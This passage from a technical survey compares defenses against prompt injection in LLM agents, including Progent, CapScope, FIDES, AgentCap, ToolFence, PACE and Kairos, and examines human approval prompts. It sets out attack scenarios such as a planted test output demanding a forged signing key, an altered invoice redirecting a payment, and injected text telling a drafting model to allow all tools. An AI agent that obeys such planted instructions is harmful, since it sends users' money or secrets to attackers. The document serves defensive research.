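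Progent could not have completed this task with P1 alone. The to-do email showed that the task required Slack, and the planted email could similarly make it appear to require sending mail. Somebody has to approve the added permission to use Slack and refuse the one to send mail.

### How the solver compares two policies

Let $A(P)$ be the set of all tool calls that policy $P$ allows. A new policy $P'$ is a narrowing if

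$$A(P') \subseteq A(P),$$

that is, if the old policy already allowed every call that the new one allows. Otherwise it is an expansion. An unchanged policy counts as a narrowing.

The sets can be enormous, because a recipient may be any string. Progent therefore uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values satisfy a logical formula. For each tool, the solver in effect looks for arguments that the new policy allows and the old one doesn't. When P3 replaces P2, it finds none, because P2 allowed messages to anyone, including alice. When a fooled model adds `send_email`, the solver finds a call to eve@evil.com that P3 would have blocked. Removing a `forbid` rule can also expand what the policy allows, even though it makes the policy shorter.

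A change that both adds and removes permissions is harder to classify. Suppose the fooled model adds permission to email eve@evil.com but removes permission to read emails. The new policy is neither broader nor narrower overall, and Shi and colleagues describe this case inconsistently. In their overview, an update is an expansion if the set of allowed calls becomes "strictly larger", and otherwise a narrowing. Read literally, that would let the mixed change through without approval. Their formal definition and algorithm use the subset test above, which the mixed change fails because it allows one new call. Progent therefore correctly treats the change as an expansion, and anyone who reimplements Progent should follow the formal definition.

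### What monotonic confinement guarantees

Shi and colleagues call the resulting property monotonic confinement: the set of calls an agent may make can't grow without explicit approval. The proof is short. Progent applies an update automatically only if it passes the subset test, so between two approvals

$$A(P_0) \supseteq A(P_1) \supseteq A(P_2) \supseteq \dots$$

Because a subset of a subset is a subset of the original, no series of automatic updates can allow a call that $P_0$ blocked. This holds even if an attacker fully controls the drafting model during the updates, provided that every tool call passes through Progent and the software works correctly.

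The guarantee limits how the policy changes, but it doesn't ensure that the first policy is good or that a later narrowing is correct. Suppose the Slack lookup in step 2 had returned the attacker's handle, "eve", as the user's. Changing the permitted recipient from anyone to eve is a narrowing, so Progent would apply it without asking. Monotonic confinement would still hold, and the agent could send the summary only to the attacker.

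### How Progent performed in tests

On AgentDojo, which pairs ordinary tasks with planted instructions, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, where attackers try to make the agent use a hostile tool, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved attack tools whose names and descriptions resembled those of legitimate ones. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, served as both the agent and the drafting model.

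For these results, Shi and colleagues had Progent accept every expansion automatically, to represent a user who approves everything. This makes the low rates more impressive, but it also means monotonic confinement did not contribute to them. The protection came from the drafted rules and the drafting model's resistance to the planted text.

They compared four settings on AgentDojo:

| Setting | Narrowings | Expansions | Attack success |
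|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | Not applied | Not applied | 2.5% |
| Automatic denial | Applied | Refused | Slightly below 1.0% |
| Automatic approval | Applied | Accepted | 1.0% |
| Human review | Reviewer can remove rules | Reviewer decides | 0% |

Without any updates, the first draft of the rules reduced attack success from 39.9% to 2.5%, probably because most AgentDojo requests state clearly what the user wants. Approving updates automatically then improved both security and usefulness. The security gain makes sense because most updates tighten the rules, as when P3 limited Slack messages to one person. For the human review, Shi and colleagues assumed a user with strong security awareness who would refuse to add a malicious address, so less careful reviewers may not achieve the same 0% attack success.

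Automatic denial is the safest setting that needs no human, since text the agent reads can never add a permission. But it would make the to-do task impossible, because the agent could never get from P1 to P2.

Only 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo were expansions that needed approval. A user who gives her agent open-ended tasks would probably get more approval requests. Shi and colleagues also allowed harmless read-only tools in advance, which may have lowered that share.

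The Progent paper reports that usefulness was maintained on both benchmarks and shows the scores in charts. Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results, lists percentages for an earlier version of Progent, from June 2025, in *Secure LLM Agent Task Completion on AgentDojo*. With GPT-4o, that version completed 76.3% of tasks without attacks and 61.2% under attack, and 2.2% of attacks succeeded. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini, it completed 54.66% of tasks without attacks, and 9.39% of attacks succeeded. These figures are not for the version that achieved 1.0%, and Wizwand doesn't list an undefended agent for comparison.

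Shi and colleagues also tried three adaptive attacks under automatic approval, including text that tells the drafting model to allow all tools. Attack success rose only marginally, but this offers limited reassurance. Under automatic approval an attacker only has to fool the drafting model, and Nasr and colleagues broke many defenses that relied on a model's judgment. Automatic denial doesn't have this weakness, though an attacker can still misuse whatever the first policy allows.

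The tests exclude two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent toward a different legitimate hotel. Shi and colleagues argue that an attacker who controls the hotel information could falsify it, and that even a person couldn't tell. They state that Progent doesn't cover attacks that stay within the permissions the task needs.

### Separate permissions for each agent

Some tasks need a permission that most of the agents working on them don't need. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) describes a developer who asks a coding agent to fix failing tests in a login module. A main agent, the orchestrator, has one sub-agent run the tests and another repair the source code. An attacker has planted a message in the test output saying that a signing key has changed and that the reader should write a new one into `src/auth/keys.py`. The attacker knows the new key and could forge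 logins with it.

A policy for the whole task has to allow changes to the source code, or nobody could fix the bug. If all the agents share that policy, the one that reads the planted message can also write the key. Bouras and colleagues built CapScope to separate these permissions.

Like Conseca, CapScope has a model draft permissions from trusted input, in this case the user's request and the names of the project's files. These permissions form a ceiling for the task, which the software fixes before any agent reads a file. When the orchestrator delegates work, it requests permissions for the sub-agent, and the software may add some that the sub-agent's role requires. The sub-agent receives only

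$$\Sigma_{\text{sub}} = \{\, c' \in C' : c' \preceq c \text{ for some } c \in D \,\},$$

where $C'$ is the set of requested permissions, $D$ is the ceiling, and $c' \preceq c$ means that $c'$ covers the same kind of action as $c$ and is no broader. In the example, the test runner may read the tests and run them but may not write anything. It can still report the planted message to the orchestrator.

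For their experiment, Bouras and colleagues used five small Python projects, each with one bug. An orchestrator worked with a test runner, a patcher and a verifier, all driven by the model Qwen3.5-Flash. The planted instruction asked for an action that could be legitimate in other maintenance work, such as running one of the project's own utilities or writing to a project file. It appeared in one of five places: the README, the instruction file `AGENTS.md`, a file describing a skill, a comment in the source code, or the output of the tests. With four sets of permissions and three trials of each combination, this makes

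$$4 \times 5 \times 5 \times 3 = 300 \text{ runs.}$$

An attack counted as successful if it left a unique marker on the disk, whether or not the agents also fixed the bug.

| Permissions | Attacks that succeeded | Bugs fixed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
| One fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
| One policy drafted for the task | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
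| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

The fixed list blocked familiar dangers such as deleting whole directories or reading password files, but it made almost no difference because the attacks looked like ordinary work. The policy drafted for the task helped more, but CapScope reduced successful attacks from 33 to 3 while fixing at least as many bugs. That difference is too large to be chance, though the test covered only five tiny projects and one model, so the result may not hold for large software projects.

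| Where the instruction was | Successes with one drafted policy | Successes with CapScope |
|---|---|---|
| README | 7 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| `AGENTS.md` | 11 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Skill file | 7 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Source comment | 4 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Test output | 4 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

All three attacks that still succeeded came through `AGENTS.md`, which the software loads automatically as instructions for the agent. Bouras and colleagues give two explanations. A permission can be broader than the subtask needs, for example by covering a whole directory instead of one file. Injected text can also influence how the orchestrator describes a subtask, so that the sub-agent receives the permission the attacker wants. The ceiling still applies, but an attack that stays within it can succeed.

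CapScope took more than twice as long on average as the unrestricted agents, partly because a deceived model kept trying after a refusal. The model proposed the attack in 34 of CapScope's 75 runs, and did so repeatedly in 27 of those 34. Five runs reached the 15-minute time limit. The median run took 208 seconds, well below the mean, so a few very slow runs account for much of the difference.

These results don't show that CapScope is better than Progent. The policy drafted for the task resembled Progent's first draft but couldn't change during the run. Shi and colleagues also say that Progent can give each sub-agent its own policy, although their test with several agents used one policy for all of them.

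CapScope also doesn't control what an allowed command does internally. The test runner is allowed to run `pytest`, which executes code from the project. An attacker who can change that code can make it write a false key during the test, without having to persuade the model to write one. Bouras and colleagues therefore recommend a sandbox as well. CapScope is more useful against an attacker who can change only a document or a comment.

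### When the drafted rule is wrong

Enforcing a rule exactly helps only if the rule is right. Two of CapScope's seven failed repairs happened because the drafting model hadn't given the patcher permission to write to the source code, and no human was available to correct the mistake. Rules that are too broad are harder to notice than rules that are too narrow.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) objects more fundamentally that Conseca uses one language model to protect another and so adds a new target for the same kind of attack. This objection seems too pessimistic as long as the drafting model reads nothing that an attacker wrote. The model may still make mistakes, but the attacker can't choose them. At most, he can try common requests in his own copy of the product and look for rules that tend to be too broad.

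The objection applies better to the model that updates Progent's policy, because that model does read tool results. Villa and colleagues warn that hostile text in those results could lead it to relax the rules. They leave out Progent's solver test, which addresses much of this concern. With the test, a deceived model can only propose an expansion, so the danger depends on how the approver handles the proposal.

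Villa and colleagues also note that an agent could combine several permitted actions into something harmful. Conseca, like ScopeGate, checks each action separately, so it can't stop an agent from flooding inboxes with individually harmless emails, an example Tsai and Bagdasarian give themselves.

Showing the drafted rules to the user would catch some mistakes, but others are hard to see. Conseca's prototype writes its conditions as text patterns. A pattern that checks whether an address contains "@work.com", but not whether it ends that way, also accepts `eve@work.com.evil.com`. Many users would approve such a rule without noticing. Simpler rules, such as a list of complete addresses, are easier to check.

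A company can also write a few permanent rules that no model can change. Progent checks these generic policies first, and a call they forbid stays blocked whatever the drafted policy contains. If the generic policy has no rule for a call, Progent checks the drafted policy, which may allow it. The algorithm therefore doesn't guarantee what Shi and colleagues claim, that the combined policy can never allow more than the generic policy does alone. A company that wants a firm limit has to write explicit `forbid` rules. Mellafe Zuvic's ban on model-written rules avoids the problem but requires someone to foresee every task.

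### When a message asks for more permissions

An attacker who knows the policy can change has a reason to attack it. His email can claim that the task requires another tool, and the drafting model may pass this on as a reasonable request. The solver shows that the proposed policy is broader, but it can't determine whether the user would want that.

Refusing every such request is safe but makes some ordinary tasks impossible. CapScope can ask the user to approve a single additional permission, although Bouras and colleagues switched this off in their experiment. *APPA* (2026) proposes a narrower approval that covers one exact call and leaves the agent's permissions unchanged. In the to-do example, the approver would allow the agent to send this summary to alice on Slack, and a second message would need a second approval. That limits the harm from a bad decision but requires more approvals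 than Progent, where one approval can cover the rest of the task.

Whoever answers these questions needs to know why the agent is requesting the permission. In the to-do example, the requests to use Slack and to forward the inbox both arrived by email, and both would lead to an expansion of the agent's permissions. The user had named one of those emails in her request, but a stranger had put the instruction in the other. Progent's rules contain only tool names and conditions on arguments, so they can't express that difference.

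## Can a permission depend on where the data came from?

A guard could tell the request to use Slack from the request to forward the inbox if it had a record of who wrote each one. Several newer systems track the provenance of each piece of data, meaning where it came from, and let a rule depend on it. A company can then allow its agent to pay only account numbers that come from the vendor database, without listing the numbers in the rule.

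### One invoice, two sources

Suppose an employee asks an agent to pay the July invoice from Northgate Paper, a supplier. The invoice arrived by email. The company also has a record of each vendor's bank account, in a database that only the accounts department can edit. An attacker has broken into Northgate's mailbox and altered the invoice, which now says that Northgate has changed banks. The model believes it and emits this call:

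```
send_payment(
  account = "acct_7731",     (copied from the invoice)
  amount  = 1840.00          (copied from the invoice)
)
```

The employee asked for a payment, so the tool is the right one. The amount, $1,840, is what the company owes, and the account number is well formed. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) calls this attack within-tool hijacking, because the attacker keeps the tool the user wanted and changes a sensitive argument. A check on values would catch it only if the guard had a current list of approved accounts.

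The company wants a different rule for each field. The agent may take the amount from the invoice, since it has nowhere else to find it, but it must take the account number from the vendor record. An attacker could still inflate the amount, so a ceiling remains useful, but the excess would go to Northgate rather than to the attacker.

A company that makes only this kind of payment could instead build a tool that takes a vendor's name and looks up the account, like the narrower refund tool for the shop. Provenance rules are more useful when the agent has a general tool and the right source depends on the task.

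### How a label spreads

Information-flow control, a technique from the 1970s, attaches a label to each piece of data and carries the label along as programs use the data. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of label for agents. An integrity label marks data as untrusted if an attacker could have shaped it, and as trusted otherwise. A confidentiality label records who may read the data.

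If a program derives $z$ from $x$ and $y$, then $z$ gets the more restrictive of their labels, called the join:

$$\ell_z = \ell_x \sqcup \ell_y, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \mathbf{T} \sqcup \mathbf{U} = \mathbf{U}.$$

For confidentiality, the label can be the set of permitted readers, and the join of two labels is their intersection. If Ann, Bo and Cy may read one document and Bo, Cy and Di may read another, only Bo and Cy may read a summary of both.

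A policy then sets the worst label that each part of a tool call may have. Writing $\ell \sqsubseteq \pi$ to mean that label $\ell$ is no more restrictive than $\pi$, the guard allows a call if

$$\ell \sqsubseteq \pi_f \quad \text{and} \quad \ell_i \sqsubseteq \pi_i \ \text{ for every argument } i.$$

Here $\ell$ is the label of the context in which the model decided to make the call, $\ell_i$ is the label of argument $i$, and the $\pi$ terms are the limits in the policy. For the invoice, the company would require T for the decision to pay and for the account, but accept U for the amount.

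This blocks the attack, but it also blocks the honest payment. Nobody can reliably determine which parts of its context a language model used, so the cautious assumption is that its output depends on all of them. Once the model has read the invoice, anything it writes is therefore untrusted, including an account number that it copied correctly from the vendor record. The payment can go through only if the model never reads the invoice:

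| Part of the call | Required label | Label if the model has read the invoice | Label if the invoice stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to pay | T | U | T |
| Account, from the vendor record | T | U | T |
| Amount, from the invoice | T or U | U | U |
| Result | | Blocked | Allowed |

Confidentiality labels cause the same problem. For tools that send data out, Kolluri and colleagues allow a call if the model decided on it in a trusted context, or if every recipient may already read the data. The agent that serves both Alice and Bob may show revenue figures only to Alice. A summary of those figures would have a label that excludes Bob, so if a stranger's email prompted the agent to send him the summary, the guard could block the call. But once the figures are in the context, every later answer gets the same label, even if it has nothing to do with revenue.

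### How FIDES hides untrusted text

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built a system at Microsoft that keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans the work. Their system, FIDES, could handle the invoice like this:

1. The main model calls a tool to read the invoice. FIDES stores the text in a variable labeled U and gives the model only the variable's name, `invoice_1`.
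2. The main model asks a second, quarantined model to extract the amount from `invoice_1`. This second model has no tools, and software forces its answer into a fixed format, here a number. FIDES stores the answer as `amount_1`, also labeled U.
3. The main model looks up Northgate in the vendor database. The record is trusted, so the model can read it.
4. The main model proposes a payment of `amount_1` to the account in the record.
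5. Ordinary code checks the labels, replaces the variable with its value and makes the payment.

The altered invoice could cause the quarantined model to return the wrong number, but it can't pass an instruction to the main model, because a number can't contain one. Language models plan and extract data, but they don't assign labels or apply the policy.

This works because the agent needs the same tool calls whatever the invoice contains. Costa and colleagues call such a task data independent. "Complete the tasks due today in my to-do app" is data dependent, since the agent can't choose its next tool without knowing what the tasks are. In such cases, FIDES lets the main model inspect a variable, but the model's context then becomes untrusted and the policy blocks most consequential actions. Some other designs fix the whole plan before the agent reads any untrusted data, so the data can't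 change which tools the agent uses. According to *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026), however, agents with these designs can complete almost no open-ended tasks.

With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every injection attack in AgentDojo. When Costa and colleagues turned the policy checks off, practical attacks succeeded again, so hiding the text isn't enough by itself. With the checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent under GPT-4o and 16% more under OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Those comparisons show that hiding text lets the agent complete some tasks that strict rules would otherwise block, but they don't rule out a remaining loss. Kolluri and colleagues, many of whom also worked on FIDES, put the loss from defenses of this type at up to 30% on AgentDojo.

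The guarantee depends on correct labels and policies. Costa and colleagues also assume that the user's messages, the developer's instructions and the tool descriptions are trustworthy, an assumption that may not hold for an agent that loads tools from strangers through MCP. The guarantee covers data that flows directly into a call, but not what an observer could infer from whether the agent made the call.

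In *PACE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested FIDES on WASP, a benchmark of attacks on web agents. With a Qwen model, it completed none of the harmless tasks, and the most successful group of attacks worked 40% of the time, compared with 19% for an agent with no defense. Correct labels and policies should have prevented this, so the set-up most likely left gaps. Kolluri and colleagues wrote their own labels and policies for WASP, and their improved version of FIDES completed tasks there without human help. Whatever the cause, the result suggests that people can't count on such a system to work on new tools as soon as they install it. Microsoft (2026) now offers FIDES as an experimental feature of its Agent Framework, a kit for building agents.

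### How AgentCap traces an argument

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao let the model read everything and check the origin of particular arguments afterwards. In their system, AgentCap, the developer marks each source, or even a single field of a tool's output, as trusted or untrusted. The developer also lists the arguments that need a trusted source, under the name `bound_params`. This is part of their rule for a banking agent:

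```
grant send_money {
  intent:       [pay_bill, send_payment]
  requires:     [get_balance]
  ttl:          30s
  budget:       1
  bound_params: [recipient]
}
```

The model must declare one of the two listed purposes and already have permission to check the balance. If the call passes, AgentCap issues a signed token that lasts 30 seconds and covers one payment. A separate gateway verifies the token before the call reaches the bank. No language model is involved in the decision, and each step takes less than a fifth of a millisecond.

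The last line deals with the invoice. AgentCap records the values that each source supplies, and it refuses a bound argument if only untrusted sources contain the value. `acct_7731` appears only in the invoice, so the payment fails. Northgate's old account appears in the vendor record, so AgentCap allows it, even if the model has read the invoice and the same number appears there.

That makes AgentCap much less restrictive than a label on the whole context, but it protects less. If the invoice contains an instruction to pay a different vendor, and the agent looks that vendor up, the account comes from a trusted record even though the attacker chose the vendor. The declared purpose is little help, because the model supplies it and a deceived model will declare `pay_bill`. An attacker who is one of the company's vendors could exploit this.

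Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on AgentDojo and on InjecAgent, a benchmark with 1,054 injection attacks.

| Benchmark and model | Attack success without AgentCap | With AgentCap | Fall in harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | 5.9 points |

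Some of the surviving attacks only tried to change the text of the agent's answer, which a guard on tool calls doesn't control. In the rest, either the policy hadn't bound the argument the attacker changed, or the attacker's value arrived through an unlabeled field. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao suggest that their program for checking policies before deployment could be extended to flag such gaps, but they acknowledge that AgentCap can't compensate for a source the developer wrongly trusts. They wrote their policies from the tool definitions and the benchmark's user tasks, then froze them before testing. A developer who doesn't know in advance what users will ask for would probably do worse.

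They also ran Progent on AgentDojo, where it completed 68.0% of the harmless tasks, compared with 78.4% for AgentCap. Progent completed fewer because its drafted rules often listed the allowed values for an argument, which blocked legitimate calls that used a value nobody had anticipated. A rule about the source avoids this problem, since the company can require that Northgate's account number come from the vendor record without knowing the number.

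AgentCap also gives each agent a trust score, which starts at 0.8 and falls by 30% after every refused or anomalous call. After three, the score is

$$0.8 \times 0.7^3 \approx 0.27,$$

and AgentCap cuts the agent off from its tools. This stops an agent that keeps probing for gaps. It may also give an attacker an easy way to disable the agent, since he only has to plant a few instructions that AgentCap is sure to refuse.

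### How ToolFence assigns a source to each argument

AgentCap accepts any trusted source, but the right source often depends on what the user asked for. In ToolFence, a language model reads the user's request and writes down the source of each argument before the agent reads anything from outside. Li and colleagues call these entries bindings, and an argument can have one of three:

- An attested argument must equal an exact value from the user's request or from a trusted record.
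- A derived argument must appear in the output of a particular tool, in a particular field, during this session.
- A free argument can have any value, because it isn't sensitive.

For the invoice, a good set of bindings would be:

```
send_payment, at most once
  account : derived from the vendor record, field "account"
  amount  : derived from the July invoice, field "total"
  memo    : free
```

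Ordinary code checks every proposed call against the bindings. It allows the call only if

$$\text{StageOK} \wedge \text{ToolEffectOK} \wedge \text{BindOK} \wedge (\kappa > 0).$$

The conditions are that the task has reached the stage where this step belongs, that the tool and its effect match the permission, that every argument has a value from its assigned source, and that $\kappa$, the number of uses left, is above zero. A second payment to Northgate would fail the last condition. (Li and colleagues describe the whole scheme as a Petri net, a kind of diagram in which an action can occur only when the right tokens are in place. Tool output can supply a value that a binding asks for, but it can never create a token.)

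The drafting model sometimes leaves out a step the task needs. When the agent proposes a call that no permission covers, another language model reviews it and can add a permission for it. So language models write the initial rules and handle the exceptions, while code makes the routine decisions.

Li and colleagues tested their system on ASB with Llama 3.3, removing each part to measure what it contributes. Attacks succeeded 45.4% of the time against the undefended agent and 5.1% against the full system. Without the bindings, the rate rose to 24.0%. Without the reviewing model, it was 4.8%, but the agent completed only 35.8% of the user's tasks under attack, fewer than with no defense. The increase without bindings is probably the most direct evidence that the origin of arguments matters, because that version still checked the tool and its effect.

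The results with the model Qwen3-max vary a lot with the kind of attack:

| Benchmark | Where the attack text is | Attack success without ToolFence | With ToolFence | Fall in harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Tool results | 21.2% | 0% | 2.0 points |
| ASB | Tool results and stored memory | 40.2% | 4.2% | 4.3 points |
| MCPTox | Tool descriptions | 38.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 points |
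| AgentLAB | Many records, over a long task | 76.3% | 29.4% | 1.3 points |

In AgentLAB, the attacker spreads the injection over several records that the agent reads during a long task, so the harmful step gradually starts to look like a necessary part of the work. Li and colleagues report that the reviewing model can then approve permissions that are too broad. None of the attackers in these tests adapted to ToolFence, so the zero on AgentDojo doesn't show how well the reviewing model would resist an attacker who had studied it.

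In one failure, on an AgentDojo task, the user's own request gives the attacker's account number as that of her "new landlord". ToolFence treats what the user writes as trusted, so the payment goes through without any error in a model's judgment. Li and colleagues consider this an intrinsic limit of checking provenance, because the check can't distinguish an account the user knows from one that somebody tricked her into naming.

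A similar mistake can happen with the invoice. If the employee writes "pay this invoice to the account shown on it", the drafting model will reasonably bind the account to the invoice, and the payment will go to the attacker.

### How PACE blocks paths

PACE applies a different form of the cautious label rule. It builds a graph of how data has moved between sources, tools and files during the task. Before each call with an unsafe effect, it checks for paths to that effect from untrusted or secret data. If there are any, it computes the minimum cut that would break them all, which in practice nearly always means blocking the call.

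A second check compares the call's effects with the permissions that software has compiled from the user's request. PACE needs this check because there is almost always a path. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks, PACE found something to cut in 5,842 of 6,647 recorded calls. In one test, the path check alone stopped all the AgentDyn attacks, but the agent completed none of the harmless tasks, while the undefended agent completed 66.7%. The version that Li, Wang and colleagues evaluated therefore restores a blocked call if the second check approves it.

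The strongest guarantee, that no recorded path leads from protected data to an unsafe effect, is proved for a certified version that keeps the cut in place, but all the experiments used the version that can undo it. That version still checks effects, and it had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied in 14 more. An attacker who adapted to it failed on all 30 goals outside the user's permissions, though with only 30 cases the true success rate could be as high as 11%.

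### How Kairos holds back an effect

Kairos can delay its decision on a call the agent proposes. It runs the agent in a virtual machine and controls everything that leaves the machine, so a script the agent writes can't bypass its checks. A policy names the trusted sources. Kairos allows an action if the values that steer it, such as a payee or a file path, match values from those sources and the destination may receive the data. It refuses any action that a rule forbids and holds all others while the agent continues with a temporary copy of the files or a stand-in reply. Before a held action can become irreversible, a language model or a person decides whether to release or discard it. Database systems use the same idea in transactions, which they either complete as a whole or undo.

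Hempel and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a coding agent that follows a web guide whose steps include installing a hook, a script that runs automatically whenever someone saves a version of the code. Many projects use hooks, so refusing the installation would often be wrong. Kairos holds the new file back and lets the agent continue. When the agent saves its work, the hook runs and tries to send out a user's private key. The policy blocks this attempt, which gives the deciding model good evidence for discarding the hook.

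If the agent needs a web page to continue, a stand-in is useless, so the decision to allow the request has to come before the request goes out. The agent can delay a payment to `acct_7731`, but that wouldn't help much, because nothing later in the task is likely to reveal that the account belongs to the attacker.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4.1, Kairos reduced attack success from 47.0% to 2.7%. An attacker who rewrote the injections over six rounds still succeeded in 8.8% of cases on a related benchmark. The successful attacks targeted tasks where the user had told the agent to follow a document, and the deciding model mistook the document's instructions for the user's.

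Kairos's guarantee that no outside effect happens without a release is stronger than its guarantee that it releases the right effects. The first holds even if an attacker fully controls the agent, provided that the virtual machine has no other exits and the guard's software is correct. The second depends on the policy, the deciding model and a simple comparison of values. The comparison ignores only differences in capitalization and spacing, so it may miss a secret that the agent rewrites before sending. Hempel and colleagues ran the benchmarks with Kairos connected to simulated tools, because those benchmarks have no virtual machine to guard.

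### Someone has to vouch for the data

A summary of a web page depends on the page, and a reply depends on the email it answers. *APEX* (2026), which describes another guard of this kind, concludes that a defense can't reject information merely because it is untrusted. The results on AgentDojo suggest how expensive that would be:

| System | Change in harmless AgentDojo tasks completed | What can justify using untrusted data |
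|---|---|---|
| PACE, path check alone | −63.2 points | Nothing, if the effect is unsafe |
| Kairos, refusing everything uncertain | −40.0 points | Nothing, if the value steers the action |
| AgentCap | −3.1 to −7.2 points | A trusted source that contains the same value |
| PACE, as evaluated | −0.4 to −2.9 points | Permissions compiled from the user's request |
| ToolFence, with Qwen3-max | −2.0 points | A source named in advance, or a reviewing model |
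| Kairos, as evaluated | +2.4 points | A language model that reviews held actions |

The researchers used different models and sometimes different subsets of tasks, so the table can't be used to rank the systems. The gain for Kairos may well be chance, since it amounts to about two tasks out of 97 and Hempel and colleagues ran each test once. But the gap between the first two rows and the others is too large to come from differences in models or tasks. The systems that lose little work all have some way to declare a particular use of untrusted data acceptable. The remaining attacks succeed when that declaration is mistaken, which can happen because a developer's policy marks the wrong source as trusted or a reviewing model relies on the wrong document.

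AgentDojo may also make the losses look smaller than they would be elsewhere. On AgentDyn, Kairos reduced the share of user tasks completed under attack from 55.5% to 37.1%. Approving one action doesn't approve the data behind it, so Kairos holds back the next action that uses the same value, and later steps may need that action's result. Tasks with one held action kept 90% of their usual success rate, and tasks with two or more kept 62%.

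Even a careful description of what the user wants can't prevent all harm. In APEX, software turns the user's request into a contract that specifies which effects the agent may cause and by which routes outside information may reach them. It also plants unique markers in untrusted text. If a marker appears as a recipient or a file path, the value must have come by a route the contract doesn't allow. APEX reports no successful attacks on five of six benchmarks and a 0.56% attack success rate on the sixth. But if a user asks the agent to answer an email using the information in the thread, an attacker who wrote part of that thread can influence what the reply says. The contract allows this, and the APEX paper excludes such cases from its guarantee.

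Kolluri and colleagues built Prudentia, an agent that extends FIDES by letting the user vouch for data herself. Prudentia can ask her to endorse an email before the model reads it, which changes the email's label from untrusted to trusted. If the email lists ten things to do, one endorsement replaces ten separate approvals. On AgentDojo, endorsement and better planning together reduced the number of requests to the user by a factor of up to 1.9 compared with FIDES. Kolluri and colleagues counted these requests on harmless tasks and assumed that the user would always say yes.

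An endorsement also covers whatever else is in the email. If an attacker has slipped in an eleventh item and the user doesn't notice it, the agent will treat that item as trusted. Likewise, an employee who endorses the altered invoice turns `acct_7731` into a trusted value, and the payment goes through. Nothing in the invoice looks wrong, so reading it closely wouldn't help her. To catch the change, she would have to call Northgate on a number that didn't come from the invoice.

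## When must a person approve, and what does the approval cover?

One good reason to ask a person for approval is that she may know something the agent doesn't, or be able to find it out from a source the attacker doesn't control, as the employee could by phoning Northgate. The other is that a task may need a permission that no rule grants, as when a Progent policy has to expand, and someone with the authority to grant it must then decide.

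An approval prompt is mostly a formality when the person has no way to check the request. If the software asks an employee to confirm a payment to `acct_7731` and shows her nothing to compare the number with, she knows no more about the account than the agent does and will probably say yes.

Approvals also differ in how much they cover. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) examined 15 systems and found that most ask for approval of each command or outside call. Others ask for approval of a batch of related actions, a whole plan, or a wider permission. A person who approves a plan decides once, but before anyone knows the exact arguments of the calls that will follow. If the agent asks about each call, she can see the arguments, but she may have to answer hundreds of requests a day.

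### Why people approve almost everything

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. Its users approve 97% of its permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the prompts are probably for harmless commands, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. A plan also gives them more to disagree with than a single command does.

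Anthropic had a research vendor run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of the time early in a session, but the rate fell to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic published the result to explain why it was replacing the prompts. The testers also had little to lose, because they worked in an environment built for the study. An engineer working on her own company's database would probably be more careful. But the stakes were just as low at the start of a session as at the end, so low stakes don't easily explain the decline.

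Other research points the same way. Programmers in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when they were short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of those, the software had approved the actions automatically, for example because the user had switched the prompts off. In 31, the prompt didn't tell the user enough to make a decision. (Some reports involve both.)

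Frequent prompts lead people to turn them off. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have either used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text commands that control a computer.

### What the approver sees

Even an attentive person can approve the wrong thing. The command `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets whatever code is in that script run.

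The agent may also write the explanation that the person relies on. If the altered invoice has misled the agent, it can describe the call as "pay Northgate's July invoice to their new account". The employee then bases her decision on a summary that repeats the attacker's false information.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested several approval designs on AgentDojo with simulated approvers. One approver trusts the agent's own text whenever the screen shows any. Another compares the entire approval card with what a correct card would show, and so represents an upper limit on human care. Attacks still succeeded against the second approver between 3% and 54% of the time, depending on the design, so telling users to read more carefully can't fully solve the problem. The paper proposes tying the approval to the action's actual effects and having trusted software produce the screen. The agent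 can still propose a payment to the wrong account, but it can't use its own text to hide the account number from the approver.

A person who approves actions one at a time can also miss what they do together. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes a screen that links each request to earlier actions and shows their combined effect.

An approved action or its circumstances can also change before the action runs. In an example from *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026), someone approves the payment of invoice 4711, and then the company blocks the vendor. The payment call is unchanged, but the person who approved it might not approve it now. The paper's system, EffectMatch, ties each approval to the state of the task when it was given, so the old approval no longer authorizes the payment.

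### Permission modes in Claude Code

Claude Code's users choose how much it asks them. Anthropic documents six permission modes:

| Mode | What happens when the agent wants to act |
|---|---|
| Manual | It asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or use the network |
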